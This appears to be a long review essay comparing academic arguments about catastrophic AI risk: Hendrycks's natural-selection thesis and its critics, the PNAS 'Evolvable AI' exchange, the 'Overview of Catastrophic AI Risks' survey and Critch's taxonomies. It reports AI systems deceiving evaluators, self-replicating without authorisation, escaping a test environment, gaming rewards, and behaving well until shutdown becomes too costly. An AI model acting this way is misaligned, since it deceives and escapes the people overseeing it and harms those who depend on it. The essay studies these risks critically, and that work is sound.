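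Hendrycks's appendix shows that human involvement does not guarantee human control, but not that competition rewards selfishness. If customers insist on safe products, a company that follows the market will make them.

Boudry and Friederich give two examples of competitive industries that became safer, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Some early critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode safety standards, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. Regulators deserve much of the credit in both industries.

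In terms of the model, everybody notices a plane crash, and the penalty can destroy the company, so both *d* and *p* are high. Boudry and Friederich consider that AI might be different, because a nuclear reactor can fail in a fairly small number of known ways, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways regulators haven't thought of. They reply that such an AI will also face many different tests and rules, and that none of these would specifically reward selfishness.

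AI developers also don't understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant and animal breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years and still got much of what they wanted. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when newly bred potatoes turned out to be poisonous. But people soon notice when a potato makes them ill, while an AI that behaves well whenever somebody is checking could stay in use for much longer.

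Hendrycks argued in TIME that people will tend to keep AIs they can't easily switch off, such as one built into a power grid. They could therefore select for a dangerous trait that none of them want, even if each operator decides sensibly and nobody is ruthless. Dog breeding doesn't really have an equivalent, because a breeder can stop breeding from one dog without disrupting an essential service.

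Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. If such AIs competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably come to resist attempts to switch them off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent AIs would plan their own development rather than leave it to trial and error. That would make the process less Darwinian, but it's hard to see why it would make people safer.

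In a footnote, Boudry and Friederich thank an anonymous reviewer for pointing out that bacteria often exchange genes across lineages. They had treated this kind of sharing as a sign that AI development is less Darwinian, so the example doesn't entirely support their argument.

### The 2026 paper on evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists joined the debate three years after the preprint. On 20 April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a Perspective by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, with the short title *Evolvable AI*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a standard work in evolutionary biology.

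They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They expect such systems to emerge soon and distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AIs spread in an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

Evolution experiments on computers, which researchers have run for decades, are better evidence for the ecosystem scenario than lions and liver flukes. In one system, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived off other parasites. Although the programs were very simple and their environment was closed, this parasitism evolved without anyone designing it.

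This also means that an evolving AI could be dangerous without being especially clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. AIs that copied themselves efficiently could also use up resources that people need to survive.

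Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less safe than it looks. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect who controls the animals' reproduction. Developers, however, select AIs for intelligence, which could help the AIs deceive people and escape their control. Imperfect attempts at control can also backfire, because the AIs that get around them are the ones that survive to reproduce. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in this way, and the penalty in the model favours hidden benders for the same reason.

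AIs could also evolve much faster than animals, since they can pass on what they have learned and don't have to wait for random mutations. An article from The Conversation, republished as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages. An AI could similarly look for code that would help it survive and add that code to itself. Boudry and Friederich are right that such a process is less like textbook evolution, but it could produce dangerous traits sooner.

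The Perspective's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of DNA or multicellular life. Open Forum expresses doubt that this has begun. AI systems are getting larger and more complex, and AI agents are starting to work in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Müller and colleagues agree with Hendrycks that unsupervised evolution produces selfish behaviour, and that people who think they are in charge of AI may lose control of it. But they treat breeding and open competition as different situations, a distinction Hendrycks considers unproductive. They warn that AI could soon begin to evolve in the full Darwinian sense, whereas he thinks natural selection is already happening in commercial development.

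In a later letter, they also cite the preprint as a source for their argument that human-controlled breeding can go wrong. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and their argument appeared in one of the best-known scientific journals.

### Boudry's criticism and the authors' reply

Boudry answered on 19 May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, an essay in the online magazine Quillette that also appeared in a blog version. PNAS then ran a condensed version as a commentary. The authors responded on 2 July, and Boudry replied again on the blog. Everyone involved agreed that unsupervised evolution of AI would be dangerous, so they mostly argued about how close it is.

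Müller and colleagues saw the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents repeatedly produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. But Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the system selects agents to reproduce by how well they do on coding tests that people chose, which makes it an unusually automated breeding programme.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) offer stronger evidence in *Reply to Boudry*. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that the AIs did not evolve this ability, but an AI that can copy itself onto other people's computers no longer needs a human to breed it. Boudry's rejoinder doesn't discuss these experiments, although it repeats that AI has been "under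 total domestication" for its entire existence.

One reader of the rejoinder objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape makes it difficult to call these agents totally domesticated, though it doesn't show that a population of AIs is evolving in the wild.

Control over copying is also weak for models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argued that so many people now select AIs that the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replied that having many selectors is normal in domestication. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and dog breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs. AIs should be less likely to converge on a single selfish type when many people select for different things.

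That is a good answer as long as people want different things. But Müller and colleagues also mention selection for evading filters and holding users' attention, abilities that could be useful to many otherwise different AIs. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, where the harm comes from human greed and not from blind evolution. The comparison defends the definition of domestication, but it won't reassure anyone whose main concern is the harm.

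Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for intelligence weakens control, since they have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is fairly weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to avoid control, if it ever has a reason to.

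In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" both for animals' lasting drives, which are tied to their own survival, and for the narrow targets that somebody has given current AIs. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its genes spread because the deception works. Fooling a user doesn't help a language model spread in the same way. The model produces deceptive text because it learned from text written by people, which is also why it can declare its undying love.

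Müller and colleagues had already replied that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They have the better argument here, because a person tricked into handing over a password is harmed even if the AI had no real interest in it. Boudry admits that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

Boudry also argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness, since developers retrain models that show it. This is good evidence that human selection is working against the kinds of deception developers find, but not evidence about the kinds they miss. Müller and colleagues similarly write that developers can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. Boudry responds that dog breeders also went by behaviour and appearance, but concedes that doing so with AI carries some risk.

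Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, but doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry also expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones.

In a footnote to the earlier essay, Boudry notes as an exception that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. This is the most worrying precedent, since humans won by being more intelligent. Boudry replies that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones and not just with slow-witted prey. This reply is reassuring only if the domesticated AIs are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal.

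The two sides also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. For example, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. But Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

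Such a ban would need a way to tell which systems it covers. A second letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggests checking each system for five things:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can modify them
- whether some variants do better than others
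- whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers

Developers of the most powerful agents would also have to record which version descended from which. The list is more useful than further debate over the word "Darwinian" because an inspector could go through it.

### Which premises survived

Hendrycks's premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour has held up well for AIs that reproduce without supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept it, and the digital organisms in Tierra support it. The premise does not hold for everything that meets Lewontin's conditions, and domestic dogs are a counterexample.

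Nobody has refuted the premise that natural selection *may* be a dominant force in AI development, because it is so cautious. But it hasn't been shown that selection already favours selfish AIs over obedient ones. That depends on how often people detect dangerous behaviour and how heavily they penalise it. None of the papers estimate these quantities, so Hendrycks's conclusion about the most influential AIs remains unproven. The claim that AIs that escape supervision are dangerous is easier to defend, and it is the part of the argument that journal articles took up.

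Cowen's criticism appeared within weeks, but journal responses were slower at first. The first full journal reply took a year and a half, and the biologists' paper took three years. Once the argument had reached PNAS, the journal published the authors' reply to Boudry in just over ten weeks, though his criticism was already on his blog by then.

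## An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks

Three months after the natural selection preprint, Hendrycks released a broader survey with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also of the Center for AI Safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* appeared on arXiv in June 2023 and reached its sixth version that October. It spends a few pages on each of about a dozen routes to disaster, including the natural selection argument, whereas Carlsmith had followed a single route step by step.

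The three authors hardly discuss probabilities. They say that some of their scenarios are more likely than others and that some couldn't happen together, but they think it is safer to consider in advance what could go wrong. They do write that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

In an appendix of frequently asked questions, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues for developing AI slowly enough to keep existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. In the terms of Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper, that is five nines of reliability. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% is over 10,000 times that level.

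### Four kinds of cause

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort the dangers by what causes them, using distinctions from a 2016 workshop paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use an AI system to design a virus |
| AI race | Structural | Rival armies hand decisions to AIs, and a false alarm starts a war |
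| Organizational risks | Accidental | A careless company lets a dangerous system leak |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI system behaves well until nobody can afford to switch it off |

Sorting risks by cause makes it easier to see who could prevent a disaster. Limiting access to AI might stop a terrorist, but it won't make a careless company more careful or fix a system with the wrong goals. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also notes that many dangerous technologies involve the first three kinds of risk, and that only the risk of rogue AIs is unique to AI.

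"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" accepts that its categories overlap. In one of its examples, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its AI system leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. Adding up separate risk estimates for the four categories would count a disaster like that three times.

### Malicious use

The main example of deliberate harm in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is an engineered pandemic. The paper cites an estimate by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and predicts that AI assistants will multiply that number. The price of gene synthesis is also halving about every 15 months, a rate that would reduce it by a factor of 256 in ten years. Since one attacker is enough to start a pandemic, it doesn't help much that nearly everybody with the skills would never misuse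 them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites ChaosGPT as evidence that somebody would try to use AI to destroy humanity. This open-source project turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent with instructions to do so. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. The project may well have been a joke, but someone made it only a month after GPT-4's release in 2023. The paper also mentions that about 3% of people are psychopaths or sociopaths. That is a much weaker argument, because hardly any of them want to kill everyone.

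The paper's main remedy is to limit access. Developers would offer the most dangerous systems only through cloud services, check who their customers are, and pay for harm their systems cause. But the paper also warns about governments and companies that keep AI to themselves. A dictator with AI could watch a whole population without millions of willing officials. The regime might also survive the dictator's death, which is when many earlier regimes have fallen.

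*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that any AI system that could cause a catastrophe should either not exist or be controlled by a democratically accountable body. The closest it comes to describing such a body is a suggestion that countries could develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics at CERN.

### The AI race

In a race, each company or country has good reasons to hurry, and everybody ends up less safe. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" illustrates this with the military leaders from Hendrycks's natural selection paper, who now face a 99% chance of defeat if they don't automate. The overview says that rational leaders may accept the 10% chance of losing control that comes with automating.

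Whether that is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Suppose that automating would rule out defeat and that losing control would mean extinction. If *E* is how bad extinction would be and *D* is how bad defeat would be, automating makes sense when

0.10 × *E* < 0.99 × *D*

So the leaders should automate only if they consider extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Most people would put the ratio far higher, but leaders who expect to die if they lose may not.

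"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" cites Microsoft as evidence that companies already put competition ahead of safety. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race had begun. Another executive wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Within weeks, the chatbot was threatening users. The threats had no serious consequences, so the episode is better evidence of the company's priorities than of catastrophic risk.

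A race between automated armies could go wrong much faster. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms reacted to each other and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, though the market soon recovered. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems would retaliate against each other before anyone could step in, with no such chance to recover.

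"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes regulation that binds every developer, so that caution is no longer a disadvantage. That works within one country, but countries also need to be able to check each other's compliance. For this, the paper proposes tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, much as inspectors track uranium.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook that grew out of the survey, gives this idea its own section. Hendrycks explains that chips are physical objects that only one user can run at a time, while anybody can copy data or an algorithm. A few companies also control the chip supply, and in 2023 a single Taiwanese firm made the vast majority of advanced AI chips. Hendrycks concedes that the approach would weaken if people learned to train dangerous systems with much less computing power.

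### Organizational risks, from hazard to ideal

Each of the survey's four parts describes hazards, tells at least one fictional story, makes suggestions and ends with a "positive vision" of how things should be. The format works well, and the part on organizations is a good example.

Accidents happen even when nobody is malicious and there is little competition. The Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, after the space race had mostly ended. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed.

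AI developers understand their systems less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors, and serious flaws can stay hidden for years. Researchers found one in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Amateurs who knew about the flaw could beat KataGo consistently.

In the story, an AI company has hired a chief risk officer only to comply with regulations. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives reply that competitors have done much less about safety, and the officer reluctantly signs off. Months later, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to get surprisingly far into a bank's network. The company fixes that particular problem and plans an even larger model. The officer asks for a delay, loses the argument and resigns, but cannot speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists then use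 the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that companies appoint a chief risk officer, have an internal audit team that reports to the board, and hire outsiders to look for dangers. It also suggests that they assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety and show that a system will be safe before they start training it.

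The company in the story already had a chief risk officer, and this didn't help. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that the officer carefully review important decisions, which is a weaker power than a veto. Requiring the company to prove its plans safe would have been more useful, because the other executives could not then have relied on the lack of a disaster so far. But that only works if somebody outside the company judges the proof, and the paper doesn't specify who.

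The paper's positive vision is of companies full of cautious people, with few small failures and executives who are not naturally optimistic. A company with such executives seems unlikely to have got started, because founding one usually takes optimism.

The story also shows how much the categories overlap. The executives use their competitors as an excuse, and terrorists cause the damage, so it could have illustrated the AI race or malicious use just as well.

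### Rogue AIs

A rogue AI pursues goals that conflict with people's interests. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes four ways this could happen and acknowledges that these mechanisms are more speculative than the other dangers it covers.

The best-documented is proxy gaming, also called reward hacking. A 2019 study looked at software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill each patient was. Because less money went to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, the software identified fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have. This is good evidence that it's hard to give a system the right goal. But the software did not resist correction, and people could fix it once they noticed the problem.

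An AI system's goals could also drift. For instance, it could come to value power for its own sake, as in the accounts of flawed training that Hendrycks had contrasted with natural selection. The authors call this their most speculative topic.

The passage on power-seeking relies heavily on Carlsmith and reduces his six premises to three: the ones about incentives and the difficulty of alignment, and a claim that some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people. The paper calls these premises plausible but not certain, and gives no numbers. Its reference list cites Carlsmith's argument as a 2023 Oxford University Press publication, but the press didn't publish the chapter until September 2025, so anyone who used the list to check whether the argument had been peer reviewed would have been misled.

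Finally, an AI system could deceive people. In one example, researchers were training a robot arm to grasp a ball, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. It did this because training had rewarded the appearance of success, not because it planned to fool anyone. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" raises the concern that a much more capable system could work out that it was being tested, behave well until it had enough power, and then stop.

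Among other remedies, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes an international off-switch that countries including the US, the UK and China would set up together to quickly shut down AI systems everywhere. It also advises against using AI in infrastructure that would be too costly to switch off. This second proposal matters at least as much as the first, because an off-switch is of little use if nobody is willing to press it. In the paper's story about a rogue AI, people depend on the system so heavily by the time it misbehaves that shutting it down would be extremely expensive.

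### Three claims and their sources

The survey has more than 140 references, many of them about accidents and discoveries outside AI, and it covers its examples quickly. Three of the more striking examples differ greatly in how well the cited sources support them.

In the first, researchers in 2022 took an AI model for designing medicines and changed it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons "entirely on its own". The source is a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Fabio Urbina and colleagues about their own experiment. The number and time are correct, and the molecules included known chemical weapons as well as new ones that the model predicted would be more toxic. But Urbina and colleagues had chosen the data and reversed the scoring, so the model did not do it entirely on its own. They also did not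 make any of the molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong.

The experiment still shows that a tool for avoiding harm can be turned into a tool for causing it with very little effort. But the tool produced only candidate molecules, which an attacker would still have to make and use. Later in the textbook, Hendrycks drops this qualification and writes that researchers have demonstrated that such tools can create chemical weapons, when they have shown only that the tools can list possible ones.

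The second claim is that OpenAI researchers, while tidying up some code, accidentally reversed the reward for a language model they were training to write positive text. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, who made the mistake, reported in a 2019 preprint that the model's text became negative and sexually explicit while they were asleep. "Hateful" is an embellishment, but the claim is otherwise well supported. The mistake did no harm because the model was still in training. A similar error would matter more in 2026, when developers train systems that can act on their own.

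The third claim is the weakest. According to the survey, Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The survey cites a 2014 article by Dan Lamothe titled *Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, but doesn't mention the Air Force's denial. The story may be true, since Blair had worked with the missiles and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny it, but only his word supports it.

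"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also contains smaller errors. For example, a passage on how experts misjudge new technology says that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from nuclear fission, but he made the remark in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission.

None of this weakens the survey's main arguments much, since they rarely depend on a single example. But readers should look up a striking detail before repeating it.

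### Stories of destruction and stories of survival

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to organise the subject around ways things could go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, cite the survey as an example of this approach. They observe that when people hear a story about AI destroying humanity, they naturally point out how speculative it is. Simon Goldstein had given Hendrycks and his co-authors feedback on the survey.

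They propose starting from the ways in which humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

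Sceptics then have to say which of these they expect and why. Each has problems. A ban, for example, would need every country to agree to it, even though each would benefit from breaking it.

This approach also produces a probability. If *f*₁ is the chance that the first layer of protection fails, and each later *f* is the chance that the next layer fails when all the earlier ones have failed, then

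P(doom) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

If each of the four layers had a 50% chance of failing, the total risk would be about 6%. The survey's limit of 0.001% per century is much stricter, allowing a total risk of about 0.03% over 3,000 years. To meet it, four equally reliable layers would each have to work about 87% of the time, even after all the earlier ones had failed.

Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six steps also applies here, since each extra layer makes the total smaller. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. They therefore disagree with the survey more about how to present the danger than about whether it exists.

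Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe a gradual loss of control and growing dependence on AI as an existential risk. A narrower definition of existential risk excludes a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Someone who accepts that definition could agree with the survey's predictions about the economy and still not regard the outcome as existential.

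The four survival stories are better for judging the overall risk, because people who use them have to consider everything that would have to fail. The survey's categories are more useful to a company or a regulator deciding what to do next, because a survival story such as "oversight" is too general to settle a specific decision like whether to hire an auditor.

The survey's appendix also answers the objection that worrying about catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. It argues that society can work on both, and that present harms can grow into catastrophes, as when surveillance helps a dictatorship become permanent. In the textbook, however, Hendrycks leaves out many present harms, such as privacy breaches and environmental damage, because he says other writers have covered them well.

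### From preprint to textbook

The acknowledgements list five people who helped draft the survey and another 22 who gave feedback. As with the natural selection paper, readers can't see what these people thought of the survey.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also appeared in instalments on the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum, under the title *Catastrophic Risks from AI*. The Center offered an audio version through its newsletter.

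The survey then became the first chapter of Hendrycks's textbook. The Center announced the book and a free online course, with nine weeks of discussions and a four-week project, in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Center for AI Safety, 2024). The book was then available online but not yet in print. In November 2024, Hendrycks (2024) posted all 603 pages to arXiv. The printed edition is dated 2025. According to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message to an online discussion group, the Center still offers the book free as text and as an audiobook.

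The chapter keeps most of the paper's text and all of its title except "An". Hendrycks is now the only named author, and in the acknowledgements he credits Mazeika and Woodside with major contributions. The chapter omits the paper's suggestions and positive visions, which makes sense because later chapters cover remedies. The Center for AI Safety matches each of the four risk categories to one of those later chapters, but it calls the match imperfect and describes the chapter as an informal overview.

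Some of the book's language is milder than the survey's. The survey called it "alarmingly common" for leading AI researchers to want AI developed as fast as possible, and the book calls it "common". The survey's abstract described rogue AIs as far more intelligent than humans, while Hendrycks's summary on the book's website refers to systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks".

The publisher's reviewers may have influenced these changes. The book was published by CRC Press, part of Taylor & Francis. According to the group's guide for authors, *Submit your book proposal*, a committee or editorial board must approve a proposal before the author gets a contract. Outside experts also assess proposals. Reviewers for Routledge, another part of the group, usually receive the proposal, a sample chapter and a short questionnaire. They are normally anonymous and can choose to be paid in money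 or books.

This procedure tests whether a book is worth publishing, and reviewers can complete it before most of the book is written. AUPresses (2023), the association of university presses, considers it good practice for a press that has offered a contract based on a proposal to send the complete manuscript out for review as well. CRC Press is a commercial publisher and doesn't have to follow that advice.

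No public record shows who reviewed Hendrycks's textbook for the publisher, or whether they read the first chapter. Hendrycks thanks reviewers inside and outside the Center, but doesn't say that the publisher chose any of them. The book opens with praise from three computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but publishers print such endorsements to sell books, and they don't replace a referee's report. The editors of the Oxford volume with Carlsmith's chapter at least announced that it was peer reviewed.

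The textbook seems to have had fairly light editing. Hendrycks's team supplied camera-ready copy, the finished pages from which the publisher printed the book. The first chapter still says that its section on malicious use will end with strategies for reducing the risk, although Hendrycks had cut them. One entry in a later reading list consists only of "ho2023international", a label authors use to track references. Catching such mistakes is a copy editor's job, and a referee could have read the whole book without mentioning them. But the textbook also repeats the story about the eight zeros without the Air Force's denial, which a referee who looked up the story would have found.

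## Critch's two surveys of existential and societal-scale risk

Critch and Russell (2023), both at Berkeley, sorted the dangers of AI by accountability in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, meaning by who created the AI, whether they acted together, and what they expected or intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which came out the same month, June 2023, sorts them by source.

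Andrew Critch had used a similar scheme in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a longer report on human extinction written with David Krueger. The report considers how each of 29 areas of technical research might help people survive advanced AI. Krueger later urged researchers in the field to write for academic readers.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk, so they didn't try to show that extinction was likely. They did give a quick reason to worry more about human activity than about natural disasters. Nature has not wiped people out in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, then gives

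(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1%

for the next century. They treat this as an upper limit, and it is a generous one. Counting all of the 3,000 or so centuries that our species has existed would bring it down to about 0.03%.

The report's main new concept is prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if using it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone alive agreed to do so.

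Critch and Krueger preferred the concept of prepotence to superintelligence, which usually means being much smarter than people at practically everything. An AI system could be prepotent with much narrower abilities. It might do science and engineering better than all human experts together, or be so persuasive that countries hand over their resources. It might also just copy itself too fast for anyone to respond, as a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself.

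Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive it. They expect this to be the usual outcome unless people work hard to prevent it, because humans need very specific temperatures, air, water and food, while machines can already operate on Mars. They think a prepotent AI picked at random would probably be as deadly to humans as a planet picked at random.

Developers train and test AI systems to be useful to people rather than picking them at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. Their argument therefore shows that survival would take work, but not how likely extinction is.

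The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomed the new vocabulary. In *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader on LessWrong thought that using extinction as the threshold for misalignment might be too restrictive. This complaint is fair, because under that threshold an AI that kept a small human population alive in captivity forever would not count as misaligned.

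### From a research direction to human survival

Critch and Krueger describe people's use of AI as delegation and group the 29 research directions by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. Within each group, the research is meant to help people understand AI systems, instruct them, or regain control when instructions fail.

Most safety research at the time dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argue that this one-to-one arrangement wouldn't last, because the owners of a powerful system would sell copies, competitors would imitate it, and outsiders would demand a say in its use. A method for making one AI serve one person could therefore lead companies to release many AIs with conflicting aims before anyone understood how they would interact.

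For each direction, they give an everyday analogy, a scenario in which the research would reduce the risk of extinction, some existing work to build on, and possible side effects. Direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", for example, is about identifying the resources a group would need to build prepotent AI. Governments would need to know this to inspect every group that could build it without inspecting everyone who owns a computer.

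Some US regulations apply only to farms above a certain size or storing more than a certain amount of fuel. Governments could similarly set thresholds for data, communication bandwidth or processing power. If competing developers accepted the same thresholds and let outsiders check their compliance, they could worry less about each other's secret projects and would have less reason to race.

Nobody can find the right thresholds by building many prepotent systems, so Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, where researchers can measure how much speed and memory an algorithm needs to beat people or other algorithms. Researchers could then study when a fast learner permanently dominates a slow one, and apply the results to computer models of human thinking. The eventual aim is a theory that predicts which side would win without running the contest.

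This research could backfire. Experiments on dominance might produce systems that are good at dominating, and publishing the thresholds would show malicious groups what to acquire. Developers might also stay just below the limit, as drivers do with speed limits, so regulators should account for this when they set it.

The idea of capacity criteria remains relevant. TASRA cites a proposal that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, made to a US Senate committee in 2023. It would require companies to report large systems, for example clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. These thresholds look more like sensible round numbers than products of the theory that Critch and Krueger had hoped for.

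The method is less helpful for choosing between research directions. A scenario can show that a direction might matter, but someone with enough imagination could write one for almost any direction. Some directions also conflict. For example, one is to keep a committee's discussions private from the AI it oversees, and the next is to teach the AI to model those discussions. Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary" and don't rank the directions.

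### Classification by accountability

TASRA covers harm to whole societies as well as extinction. Critch and Russell borrowed its structure from fault trees, which safety engineers build by starting with a failure they want to avoid and splitting it into cases that cover every way it could happen.

Critch and Russell assume that AI has caused harm on the scale of a society, and then ask up to five questions about the AI's creators, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of risk.

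| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading algorithms set off the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
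| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference | A company ignores warnings about a profitable product |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | Terrorists build an AI for an attack |

If the answer to all five is yes, the type is state weaponization, as when a government uses armed drones for mass killing.

The email assistant example shows how well-meaning creators can cause harm they didn't expect. The assistant suggests replies, explains them, and learns from which suggestions people send. When Julia invites a user to a party, it suggests arriving late and adds that there is no need to mention the earlier plans with Kevin, since Julia might be jealous. Users send more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, so it learns to do that. Its creators measured how much people used the product but forgot to ask users how they felt.

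### One story, step by step

In another story, a company called X-corp uses automated A/B testing, which tries different settings on users and keeps those that attract more users. The software finds settings that make X-corp grow faster by leading users to cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit. The auditors can't make sense of the software and find no fault, and X-corp carries on.

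1. X-corp built and runs the system, so there is a unified creator.
2. It probably expected a major impact, since it was trying to expand its user base as far as it could. The story doesn't say this outright.
3. Employees had warned of the risk, so X-corp had reason to expect harm.
4. It wanted users and money and did not set out to hurt anyone, so this is willful indifference.

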